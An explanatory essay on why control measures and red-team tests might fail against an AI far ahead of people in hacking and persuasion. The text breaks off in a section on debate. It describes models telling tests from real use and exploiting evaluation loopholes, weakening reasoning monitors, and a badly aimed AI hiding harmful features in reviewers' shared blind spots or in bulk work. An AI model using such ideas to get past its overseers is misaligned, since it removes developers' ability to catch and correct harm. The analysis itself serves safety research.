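# Wildly superhuman AI in hacking and persuasion, and why human checks would fail against it

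## The argument in outline

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, operate computers and carry out research projects. Their developers cannot be sure what aims training has given these systems, so they rely partly on people and other AI systems to check what an AI produces and stop whatever seems dangerous. But an inspector who does not understand a piece of work, whether or not an AI produced it, cannot say whether it is safe. Some AI safety researchers have argued that if an AI were far enough ahead of people in computer hacking or persuasion, its checkers would not understand its work well enough to judge it. The checks would then fail, they argue, and so would the tests developers use to try to show that the checks work.

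The doubt about aims comes from how developers make these systems. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, writes in *An Alien Mind* that AI is "grown more than designed". Training repeats a simple optimisation step a vast number of times, and nobody can fully describe the resulting system. He concludes that developers cannot assume it follows human principles by default or applies them to new situations as a person would. Developers have two main ways to encourage it to do so. They can reward behaviour that fits a written standard, usually with another AI as judge. This works well on average but depends on the training having covered the kind of situation that later arises. They can also build on examples of good behaviour in the material from which the model first learned, but later training on very hard goals can teach the model to bend good-sounding reasoning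 towards whatever achieves the goal.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a newsletter writer that the company's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Misalignment means behaviour that runs against the intended goals. The remark suggests that OpenAI does not assume its models will have good aims, but Altman gave no measurement, and the remark is not evidence that any model has a hostile aim.

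### What control measures assume

Developers use control measures to try to prevent serious harm from an AI even if its aims are bad. These measures include review of the AI's output, restricted access to data and tools, and ordinary computer security. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the approach of the AI company Google DeepMind, recommends treating the AI much as a firm would treat an insider it does not trust, by limiting what it can reach, logging what it does and auditing the logs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes similar safeguards: monitoring to detect worrying behaviour, alignment to make harmful actions less likely, and security measures to limit what the AI can access. Of these, only monitoring and security are control measures, because alignment works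 on the AI's aims and a control measure has to hold when that work has failed.

In this argument, the checker means the people who judge what the AI produces, together with the weaker AI systems they trust to help them. People could not manage alone, because there is too much to read. In 2025 Shah and colleagues still thought that humans could usually recognise an unsafe output from the systems of the day easily, and that the main difficulty was supervising a very large volume of work. The usual answer is to automate the checking, which takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it monitors. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a document with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also warn that where developers use AI to oversee AI, people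 may struggle to understand and verify the oversight itself.

People are still the last step in the chain of checks. When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. The rule is cautious, but it applies only after something has raised an alarm, so at least one checker in the chain must be able to recognise a harmful output on seeing it.

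Security measures can stop an attacker without anyone understanding the attack, but they still assume that the AI cannot find a flaw the defenders have missed. Most defences are software, and their builders cannot fix flaws they do not know about, which are called zero-days.

### The premises and the conclusion

In safeguard testing, a red team is a group of people who look for the harmful things a system can do before others find them. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test.

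1. The safety of an AI whose aims are uncertain rests partly on checking its outputs.
2. Checking protects people only if the checker can tell safe outputs from harmful ones.
3. In some domains, a large enough lead of the AI over the checker removes that ability.
4. Hacking and persuasion are such domains.
5. Tests of the safeguards fail too, because the red team can neither bring out the AI's ability nor estimate how great it is.

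If an AI is "wildly superhuman" in hacking and persuasion, a developer can trust neither the checks on it nor the evidence that those checks work. This conclusion applies only if the AI's lead is extreme, meaning that it can do things a skilled human team could not produce, or could not understand, even with months of work and good tools.

AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris made this claim in 2024 in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. They presented it as a limit on their own approach and thought that developers could probably avoid this situation. They call control measures "unlikely to work" against such an AI and see "a high risk of failure" in the tests, so the argument is best read as a strong expectation rather than a proof.

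### How well the premises stand up

An AI that could not do serious harm even if it tried would need no checking. Shah and colleagues treat this as the first kind of safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. They considered it appropriate for the models of the time but warned that it might soon stop applying. It is already harder to make this argument about hacking, because in August 2026 OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model then in preparation, might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework. The next argument is that people would check the AI's outputs, notice a harmful one and act in time to prevent the harm. A developer could do without these checks only by being sure of the AI's aims or by giving it so little access that its aims hardly mattered. An AI with so little access would do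 little valuable work. Pachocki believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Developers seem likely to keep relying on human checks, at least for now.

That checking requires discrimination may seem too obvious to need stating, but a little arithmetic shows how much hangs on it. Suppose that a share *h* of an AI's outputs is harmful, and that the checker rejects a share *d* of the harmful outputs and a share *f* of the harmless ones. Among the outputs that the checker accepts, the harmful share is

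*h*(1 − *d*) / [*h*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *h*)(1 − *f*)].

A checker who cannot tell harmful outputs from harmless ones rejects both at the same rate, so *d* equals *f*. The expression then reduces to *h*, and the accepted outputs are as dangerous on average as they would have been without checking. Such a checker can still reduce total harm, but only by discarding useful work at the same rate. To stop 99% of harmful outputs, it must also reject 99% of harmless ones. If harmful outputs look more ordinary than harmless ones, *d* falls below *f*, and checking makes the accepted outputs more dangerous on average.

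The most contestable step is the claim that a large lead takes away this power of discrimination. Shah and colleagues support a weaker claim, that supervising a system more capable than the supervisor is difficult and gets harder "as the capability gap widens", especially at machine scale and speed. Their example is a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. They also find no fundamental barrier that would stop AI at the human level, and chess illustrates how far past it a machine can go. By 2024 the best chess program had a rating of 3643 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, against a human record of 2882. That gap gives the program an expected win rate of 98.8%.

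Shah and colleagues' position falls some way short of the premise. They plan for AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence for later work. They claim that supervision gets harder as AI approaches that level, but it could do so without ever becoming impossible. They respond to the widening gap by proposing that developers use the AI's own abilities in the checking. For instance, one copy of a model could point out flaws in another's work, so that a person need only judge those flaws. If that succeeds, the AI's lead over its checker will be smaller than its lead over an unaided human.

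A checker might also read the AI's written reasoning, which can reveal an intention that the finished work does not. OpenAI has relied heavily on this kind of monitoring, but Pachocki reports that the company's evaluations indicate its ability to do so is "progressively diminishing". He expects confidence in monitoring to become an increasing bottleneck for AI progress in general.

Hacking and persuasion are especially important to the argument because control measures run on computers and people operate them. A very large lead in hacking would threaten the software on which review and restricted access depend, and a very large lead in persuasion would threaten the reviewers' judgement. Developers now warn more strongly about hacking than about persuasion. Pachocki writes that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems, and that AI agents will be able to reach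 "any but the most secure infrastructure". His essay gives no measurements to support this. The argument also requires a much larger lead than superhuman performance, which means only doing better than the best humans on a stated measure under stated conditions. An AI might find software flaws faster than any expert and still leave work that experts could follow afterwards, given a few days.

A developer who doubts the checks can test them with a red team, which tries to use the AI to cause harm or a harmless stand-in for harm. If the team fails, the developer infers that others would fail too. Shah and colleagues, discussing attacks by malicious users, call this inference naive as it stands, because a real attacker may put in much more effort. They would compensate by giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. Such advantages make up for a shortage of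 time or information, but it is much less clear that they make up for a skill that nobody on the team has and nobody knows how to elicit from the model. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the general limitation when they write that tests of alignment plans have more power to establish vulnerabilities than to establish guarantees.

Testing has become harder, though for a somewhat different reason than the fifth premise gives. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Casper and Mindermann likewise describe AI capabilities and behaviours that undermine control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. In these cases, the model behaves differently when tested.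 The fifth premise could be true even of a model that behaved the same way everywhere, if its abilities were beyond what the testers knew how to ask for or measure. Pachocki comes closer to this premise when he writes that the full extent of an AI's ability gets harder to make out as it beats people at more skills.

The failure of the tests matters so much because it leaves the developer without a warning. A developer that knew its checks had stopped working could withhold the AI, cut its access or delay the next one. An incident and some preliminary test results prompted OpenAI to take a similar step in the summer of 2026, when it stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. But if a red team cannot bring out the ability in question, it will report that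 no attack succeeded, whether the safeguards are sound or useless.

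## What counts as wildly superhuman

The argument applies only to an AI with an extreme lead, but people use the word "superhuman" for a lead of any size. Anyone who uses the word therefore has to specify whom the AI outperforms, on what measure, and how much time and help each side gets.

In chess these details hardly matter, because the best programs beat every human player under almost any conditions. They matter more in medicine. In 2017 CheXNet, an AI model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays, did better than three of the four radiologists its developers compared it with. Fewer than one person in a hundred is a radiologist, so the model was better than 99% of people at this task, but it was not superhuman in the strict sense because one radiologist beat it.

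Cost also makes the label harder to apply. OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles on which crowd workers averaged about 64%. It attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, which cost roughly $3,000 per puzzle, while a person could solve one for about $5. Few people would pay that much for the higher score, but prices can fall fast. Google's later model Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% at 52 cents a puzzle, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

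Persuasion is hard even to define as a task. A system could outdo every fundraiser at collecting small donations and still be unable to talk anyone into changing career. Its success would also depend on how much it knew about its listeners, how firmly they held their views, and whether they knew they were dealing with an AI.

A lead in one skill does not imply a lead in the next. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and sometimes to mix superhuman insight with surprising errors inside a single domain. A checker who catches an AI in a silly mistake therefore learns little about how far ahead it may be on the next task. Loose labels also lead people to misunderstand each other. Toner, in *The term AGI is almost useless*, points out that serious people have claimed that artificial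 general intelligence already exists while others put it a decade or more away.

### Measuring ability beyond the human range

A precise measure can stop working once an AI surpasses the people who apply it. Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* illustrates this with computer chess. Around 1970, the program Mac Hack VI could win some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. Researchers could have measured progress by asking grandmasters to grade each program's moves, and for decades the grades would have ranked the programs correctly. By the late 1990s the grades would have become unreliable, because the moves grandmasters prefer are not always the moves that win. A grandmaster who loses to a program may not be able to tell whether it is slightly better or vastly better. Chess programs can still be measured because they can play each other, and the results give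 a scale that needs no human judge. On that scale, Manheim notes, programs took about another decade to pull far ahead of the best players after the computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Where there is no opponent to beat, answers that people can check will sometimes show that an AI is superhuman. Manheim thinks people will probably notice when AI becomes superhuman in mathematics, because it will rigorously prove things that humans cannot. Exams are less useful because if the AI and the best humans all get full marks, nobody can tell how far apart they are. People can count self-driving cars' accidents, but the cars have to keep to the speed limit, so nobody finds out whether they would still be safer than human drivers if they went much faster.

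The most troubling cases are in medicine. Suppose an AI finds a cancer on a scan that no radiologist can see. If graders compare its answers with those of radiologists, they will mark this one wrong, and the AI will lose marks for detecting more than radiologists can. The patient may develop a visible tumour a year later, but someone would have to go back to the AI's answer to discover that it was right. Now suppose the AI recommends a drug that doctors wrongly believe would harm the patient. The doctors refuse to prescribe it, so nobody can observe how the patient would have responded.

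A clinical trial could settle that last case, but someone would have to be willing to test a treatment that doctors expect to do harm, so the obstacle is partly practical. Hacking is easier to score than medicine, because testers can set up targets and see whether a break-in works. Still, a developer cannot use a score based on human judgement to tell that an AI has moved far beyond the judges, and such a score may even make the AI look less capable.

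### The team test

Such scores become unreliable at the level of ability where the argument begins, so the definition of an extreme lead uses a comparison with a human team instead. Under this team test, an AI is wildly superhuman in a domain if it does some work there that a skilled human team, with months to work and good tools, either could not have produced or could not have understood.

An older standard of this type comes from the computer scientist John Koza, who, as Monperrus recounts, called a result "human-competitive" if it was at least as good as what a human expert could produce. Koza's standard also judges a finished result and needs no theory of the machine's intelligence. The team test is much harder to pass because it compares the AI with a group of experts instead of one and gives them plenty of time. An expert who cannot follow a piece of software in an afternoon might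 understand it fully after a month, and in that case the AI's lead is not extreme.

The team's "good tools" can include weaker AI systems that the team trusts, since the checker already has these. They cannot include the AI whose work is in question, because its aims are uncertain and it may describe its own work falsely. The team may listen to that AI's explanation, but should count it only as far as they can confirm it. The tools also cannot include a second AI of equal ability, because the comparison would then no longer be with people.

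The test is still vague about the size of the team and the number of months, and it would be impractical for a developer to assemble such a team for every output. But the test is mainly meant to clarify the claim, and the exact threshold should not matter much when an AI's lead is extreme.

A checker can face three quite different situations under this definition.

In one of them, the checkers know that they cannot explain how the output works, but it is too useful to give up. For example, a program for running a national power grid might cut losses by a fifth, though no engineer can explain how it works. The checkers cannot tell a safe version from a sabotaged one, so they can only accept both or refuse both, and refusing means giving up the savings. If they accept, they at least know that they are taking a risk. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* considers a similar future for science,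 in which AI research communities form around concepts that change faster than people can track.

An output with a hidden mechanism is worse for checkers because they believe they understand it. It looks ordinary but takes effect in a way they cannot see, so they approve it for what seem to be good reasons. Nobody raises an alarm or asks for a second opinion, and more time would not help because the checkers see nothing to investigate.

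In the mildest case, the AI produces something that people could not have come up with but could understand once someone showed it to them. If the trick is in plain view, checkers can recognise it and refuse it. They cannot prepare for it, because nobody can write a rule against a method that nobody has thought of, and a red team will not try it either. Review therefore works better than defences built in advance, but it still depends on someone pointing out the trick, and an AI with bad aims has no reason to do so. The checkers' ability to understand the trick makes little difference if the AI hides it in a large amount of routine work or acts before anyone has read the plan.

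### Speed, numbers and quality

Much of what makes AI impressive is that it is fast and cheap, and that a developer can run many copies at once. None of this requires AI to do work that people could not understand. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes the third kind, a quality superintelligence, as at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the book, a quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot do in practice, and it need not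 be better or faster at the things that humans can do.

Wildly superhuman ability is closest to Bostrom's quality superintelligence. But Bostrom meant an intellect superior across many fields, while an AI could be wildly superhuman in one field and mediocre in the rest.

More minds are a poor substitute for better ones. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet quickly. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side would be only a little faster than one. A group gains most when its members can work on separate parts of a task, and it loses time to communication. One commenter on the summary noted that far more people train as composers today than in the 18th century, without a matching increase in composers as good as Mozart, and suggested that science has the same problem. Another replied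 that earlier scientists had already made the easiest discoveries. On either account, adding more minds of the same kind brings a less than proportional return.

Speed is harder to dismiss. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. He has little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out over some years of the prisoner's own time. A team of ten working for six months puts in roughly 10,000 hours. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would do as much thinking in 36 seconds.

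Vinge nevertheless calls this "weak superhumanity", and the strong form he has in mind requires more than faster thinking. He asks whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. Most readers will say no, but the example depends on dogs lacking language and mathematics, and it is less clear that people lack anything comparable. A person with enough paper and time could carry out every step of any computer program by hand, including one that did the thinking of a superior mind. *Strong uncontainability*, an entry in an online collection of ideas about advanced AI, treats this as true only in a trivial sense, because the person would be following rules without understanding the result.

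Enough speed can meet the first half of the team test by putting an output beyond what the team could produce. The team has only months, so it couldn't finish a task that needs a million hours of ordinary work. Speed doesn't automatically meet the second half, which requires that the team couldn't understand the output. If the fast work consists of ordinary steps, a person can follow any step and check a sample of them. Understanding becomes a problem when there are so many steps, with so little pattern, that no shorter explanation exists.

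In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, Manheim wondered whether any achievement lies beyond human understanding, and suggested that people can mostly understand even superhuman chess by watching it. In reply, the writer Gwern pointed to endgame databases, which computers build by checking every possible continuation from positions with few pieces. Such a database may contain a forced win fifty moves long. The moves are provably the best, but Gwern argued that nobody really understands why, and that there may be no explanation beyond the full list of possibilities. If so, sheer computation has already produced output that people can't understand, without any deep insight.

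Manheim answered that exhaustive search has limited use. The number of possibilities grows exponentially, so nobody can search the designs for a virus or a tiny machine the way computers search chess endings. An AI that got remarkable results in such areas would need better judgement about where to look. He left open whether such judgement could yield solutions that the AI understands well and people never could. Another participant doubted even the chess example, since a good enough teacher might find an elegant explanation of those endings that nobody has written yet.

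Bostrom argues that any one of his three forms of superintelligence could eventually be used to create the others. A very fast AI of ordinary quality might design a better one, so the difference between speed and quality shouldn't reassure us too much.

### Unpredictable moves and unrecognisable plans

Vinge's essay is better known for the idea that people cannot foresee what minds greater than their own will do. He describes science-fiction writers running into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to imagine a world with such minds. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, states the idea more precisely and calls it Vingean unpredictability. If you could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play chess at least as well as it does by making the moves you predicted. So anyone who plays worse than Deep Blue cannot predict all of its moves.

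This holds for any real lead, however small, so it does not define an extreme one. A checker normally only has to judge an output after seeing it. A club player who could never have foreseen a grandmaster's move can often see its point afterwards, particularly with a few days to study it. Surprise is also not good evidence of a lead. Yudkowsky notes that an AI may be unpredictable because it searches possibilities that people have difficulty searching, while being less competent than they are overall.

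Yudkowsky uses the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" for a more demanding property. An agent has it if it knows facts that we do not and can use them to form strategies that we would not recognise in advance as successful. The word "strong" matters because computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gives plain "cognitive uncontainability" as another name for unpredictability. Yudkowsky's example is a person of the 11th century who wants to cool a house. That person could understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but even an exact blueprint of an air conditioner would look like a pointless arrangement of metal, because they would not know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a compressor.

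This comes close to the hidden mechanism, because a checker who saw the blueprint would not expect it to produce cold air. But Yudkowsky's condition and the team test can disagree in either direction. He rules out running the machine or having someone explain it, whereas a team with months and tools can experiment. A medieval team with a working air conditioner would discover within a minute what it does, though perhaps never how. Modern engineers given a device based on one unfamiliar fact might discover the fact and then understand the whole device, which would make it strongly uncontainable at first sight but within their understanding. Conversely, everyone can recognise in advance that the moves listed in the chess databases will win, so the moves do not meet Yudkowsky's condition, but nobody can explain them.

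People disagree about how much humans could eventually learn. One participant in the discussion with Manheim argued that a 16th-century person could learn how a nuclear bomb works, given textbooks that broke down the concepts, although this would not help 16th-century Britain in a war against the modern United States. Someone else objected that most people of that period could not read and could barely add. The first participant also said that the AI has to want to explain, a condition that matters more for a checker. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open the more extreme possibility that no explanation would help, just as none would help a chimpanzee understand an air conditioner.

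The same entry also gives reasons to expect more surprises in some domains than in others. Human psychology is complicated and only partly understood, and people have often found surprising ways to exploit it. Chemistry is much better understood, so even a vastly more intelligent agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Tic-tac-toe has nothing left to discover, and nobody can be wildly superhuman at it because even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy.

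### Trying the definition on examples

A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic because it multiplies ten-digit numbers faster and more reliably than anyone. But a team with paper could reach the same product within minutes, using steps that children learn at school, so the calculator is not wildly superhuman in the sense used here.

Next-word prediction is a more awkward case. Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, and they do this better than people do. A skilled team could match them by using a language model, but that would defeat the purpose of the comparison. Without one, the team would have to estimate a probability for each of many thousands of possible words, again and again, and would probably do worse even with months to spend. It also could not fully explain how the model reached its estimates. Taken literally, the definition probably covers this skill.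 Predicting a word does no harm in itself, so an extreme lead is evidently not enough for danger, and the domain must matter as well.

A much clearer case is the version of the task in which a text lists a number followed by its two prime factors, an example Manheim repeats from Yudkowsky. The writer can choose the primes first and then multiply them, but a system that predicts the text from left to right has to factor the number, and the work grows steeply with the size of the primes. If an AI could do this for numbers hundreds of digits long, no team with ordinary computers could produce its answers, but anyone could confirm them by multiplying. This would be the mildest sort of wildly superhuman ability, where people understand the output as soon as they see it.

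A thousand copies of a merely competent AI, working for a day at human speed, put in 24,000 hours, which would take a team of 24 people about six months. The result may transform a business, but a competent person could have written or read any part of it. It is hard to check because there is so much of it. Even if review took only a tenth as long as the work, one reviewer would need 300 eight-hour days. More reviewers or automated checking can solve that problem, but neither would help reviewers who did not understand what they were reading.

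The last example is a software flaw that experts missed for decades but understood at once when an AI pointed it out. They may have missed it only because nobody looked very hard. Much software gets little attention once it works, and a skilled team that spent months on the program might well have found the flaw. The discovery would count as wildly superhuman only if such a team had seriously tried and failed to make it, or clearly would have failed. Even then, human checkers could judge the flaw well once they were shown it.

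## When a weaker checker can verify stronger work

People can often judge work that they could not have done themselves, as with the software flaw that experts missed for decades but understood once an AI pointed it out. Verification means establishing that an output is correct or safe. For some kinds of work, it is so much easier than production that a checker can do it even when the AI is far more capable. Whether people can check a wildly superhuman AI depends largely on whether developers can turn "is this safe?" into a question whose answer is that easy to check.

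### Finding an answer and checking it

Anyone can multiply the primes 89 and 97 on paper in a minute and get 8,633. Someone given only the product has to search for the two primes. Trying primes in order from 2 upward, they would reach 89 on the 24th attempt. This difference in effort grows quickly with the size of the numbers. Multiplying two 300-digit primes by the school method takes about 90,000 small multiplications, which a computer finishes in a fraction of a second. Nobody has published a way to recover two such primes from their product in any reasonable time, and widely used encryption relies on that. If an AI could do it, like the text predictor in the previous section, anyone could still confirm its answers by multiplying.

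Computer scientists call the class of problems with easily checked answers NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. "Does 8,633 have a factor between 2 and 90?" qualifies because anyone can confirm that 89 divides 8,633 exactly. So does the question of whether a school can fit its classes into 30 weekly slots without giving any teacher two classes at once, since anyone can check a finished timetable for clashes. Finding that timetable may be very hard. Most computer scientists believe that for some problems in NP, finding an answer is vastly harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it.

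The definition guarantees a proof that is easy to check only when the answer is "yes". If no timetable works, there is no example to inspect, and the only known argument may have to go through a huge number of failed timetables. Safety questions have the same asymmetry. One demonstration can prove that a program has a flaw that lets outsiders in, but the checker wants to know whether the program is free of such flaws, and no single demonstration can prove that it is.

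### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematicians can make even very long arguments easy to check by writing them as formal proofs, which consist of small steps that each follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one writes the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n*, adds them to get 2*m* + 2*n*, and rewrites this as 2(*m* + *n*), which is twice a whole number. A program can check each line against the rule the writer cites without any information about why the writer chose that line, so the result does not depend on the writer's skill or honesty.

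The best-known system of this kind in current AI work is Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The part of Lean that makes the final check is a fairly small program, which people can study closely. An AI can use any method to find a proof, because this program checks only the finished proof.

In October 2026 OpenAI tried this approach on a large scale by publishing 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. The average result took ChatGPT Pro, the company's top subscription service, about three hours of computing. OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs and warned that some results without a Lean version could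 contain errors.

Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a formal version at that point. For the rest, readers must rely on experts, who are slow. News reports disagree about what the experts had done so far. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says an advisory group of mathematicians had confirmed the breakthroughs, while International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed them.

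A smaller release two months earlier left much less to argue about. OpenAI published solutions to ten problems, each open for at least ten years, with a 249-page manuscript. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with Lean proofs and that none contained a "sorry", the word Lean users write in place of a step that still needs proving.

People can verify a formal proof without understanding it. A skilled team might study a machine-checked proof for months without learning why the theorem is true, and still have excellent grounds for believing it. So in mathematics, a very large lead in ability does not by itself prevent a weaker checker from verifying an AI's work.

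People still have to check that the formal statement and its definitions match what they meant to prove, because a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem is no use to them. They also have to trust the checking program, which could itself contain a flaw. But a statement is usually far shorter than its proof, and a team has to examine the checking program only once.

### Why harmlessness is harder to prove

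Suppose an AI writes a program to sort a company's customers by name. A developer could state the requirement exactly: the finished list must contain the same customers as the original, in alphabetical order. The AI could then supply a formal proof that the program always meets this requirement. The proof would be sound even if the program also sent a copy of the list to a stranger, because the requirement doesn't cover that. The developer could add that the program must send nothing over the network, but each added requirement rules out only one kind of harm that somebody has thought of. The program might still leave the list in a file that another program sends out.

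The claim that an output does no harm covers every effect the output might have, in any situation where someone might use it. Before a checker can prove this claim, someone has to define harm. That is hard for software and harder for persuasive messages, because the same words may inform one reader and mislead another, and nobody has a definition of unfair influence exact enough for a program to apply.

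Running a program tests it in only a tiny share of the circumstances it could encounter. A program that reads just two 64-bit numbers, the usual size on modern computers, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Testers therefore pick inputs that seem likely to cause trouble, and a program can misbehave on one they did not pick.

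Checking programs also has a general mathematical limit, known as Rice's theorem. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice published a proof about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. He showed that if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

Suppose a developer had a perfect detector of harmful programs. For any program *P*, the developer could write a new program that runs *P* in a sealed-off space, where it can do no damage, and then deletes the user's files. The new program does harm if *P* eventually finishes, but if *P* runs forever, it never reaches the deletion and is harmless. The developer could therefore use the detector to find out whether *P* ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer that question for every program, so the perfect detector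 cannot exist.

Rice's theorem allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a program that prints the number 7 and stops clearly will not delete any files. A checker may also answer "don't know", and the developer can then refuse to run the program. A stricter developer could require the AI to submit a formal proof with every program and run only those whose proofs pass. This is consistent with the theorem, though the developer would have to give up some harmless and useful programs for which nobody had found a proof.

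The theorem also doesn't depend on how far ahead the AI is. It limits a superhuman checker as much as a human one, and it would hold even if every AI wrote worse programs than people do, so it is weak support for the claim that a large lead makes checking fail. A more serious problem is that the stated requirement doesn't cover everything people care about, because a more capable AI could find more ways to cause harm while still meeting the requirement.

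### How many errors reviewers find

When nobody can write down the requirement, or nobody has a proof that the output meets it, people read the output and look for errors. Experiments suggest that they miss many, even errors of familiar kinds.

In a 2013 study, researchers hired 30 developers to manually review the code of a small web application containing seven known security flaws of three common types. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of the apparent difference in skill may have been a difference in how readily they reported flaws. That matters because, by the arithmetic in the first section, a checker who rejects more of everything does not make the accepted work any safer.

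Reviewers do better when they know what to look for. In another experiment, 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed code that did not properly check its input. They were much more likely to notice the problem when they could see how someone might attack the code. Prompting them to look again also had an effect. Many never found the flaw without a familiar attack to guide them, and nobody can give reviewers that help for a kind of attack no human has thought of.

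Medical journals have run larger experiments on the same question. In 1998 Godlee and colleagues took a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted for publication, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of them. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding who had written the paper nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a difference to how many weaknesses they caught.

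Ten years later, a second *BMJ* experiment gave much the same result. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of academic publishing, the researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers, and between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each one. On average, the reviewers found between 2.58 and about 3 of the major errors. Training some of them between papers, either face to face or with a self-study package, had only small effects. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, pooled this trial with three others and found no effect of training on report quality, although the trials varied a good deal and the estimate was imprecise.

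These figures probably understate what a determined team could do. The reviewers in the training trial spent roughly two hours on a paper, while the team test allows months. A reviewer who has found two fatal errors may also see no reason to list a third. But a wildly superhuman AI would be far more skilled than its reviewers, and the people who planted these errors were not.

### What more reviewers can add

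The obvious remedy is to use more reviewers. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same things.

Suppose each reviewer misses 30% of flaws, far fewer than the *BMJ*'s reviewers missed, and that reviewers miss flaws independently of one another. The probability that five reviewers all miss a given flaw is then 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. Now suppose that 10% of flaws lie in a blind spot that all the reviewers share, and that each reviewer independently misses 30% of the rest. Five reviewers will then miss the whole 10%, plus 0.24% of the other 90%, which is about 10.2% of all flaws. In general, with a blind spot of size *b*, a miss rate *m* for other flaws and *n* reviewers, the share of flaws that gets through is *b* + (1 − *b*)*mⁿ*.

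| Number of reviewers | Flaws missed, no shared blind spot | Flaws missed, 10% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 37% |
| 2 | 9% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 10.2% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 10.0% |

Doubling the panel from five to ten reviewers hardly helps when they share a blind spot. Halving the blind spot would cut the share that five reviewers miss to about 5.2%. A developer should therefore look for checkers that fail in different ways, such as an automated tool that tests the running program, before hiring more people with the same training.

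The calculation also assumes that flaws occur at random. An AI with bad aims that knew where the blind spot was could put every harmful feature there, and they would all get through. An output that works through a mechanism no skilled human team could see is in a blind spot that all human reviewers share.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The first section mentioned a proposal to have one copy of a model criticise another's work. The hope is that an AI as capable as the one under review might find flaws that people cannot. This relies on the asymmetry described above, since a person may be able to confirm a flaw once the AI has pointed it out.

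Researchers have developed this idea into a method called debate. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers and narrow their disagreement, round by round, to a point that a human judge can settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a large change to a piece of software. One AI, the critic, claims that a function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The AI that wrote the code defends it by tracing the steps, and the critic disputes a single step that relies on a software library. The coding AI cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge then only has to look up which version the company runs, without needing to understand the whole change.

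Early mathematical results indicated that a debate judge with modest computing power could reach the right verdict on arguments far too long to read. But these results assumed the debaters had unlimited computing power, so that an honest debater could always find the flaw in a false argument.

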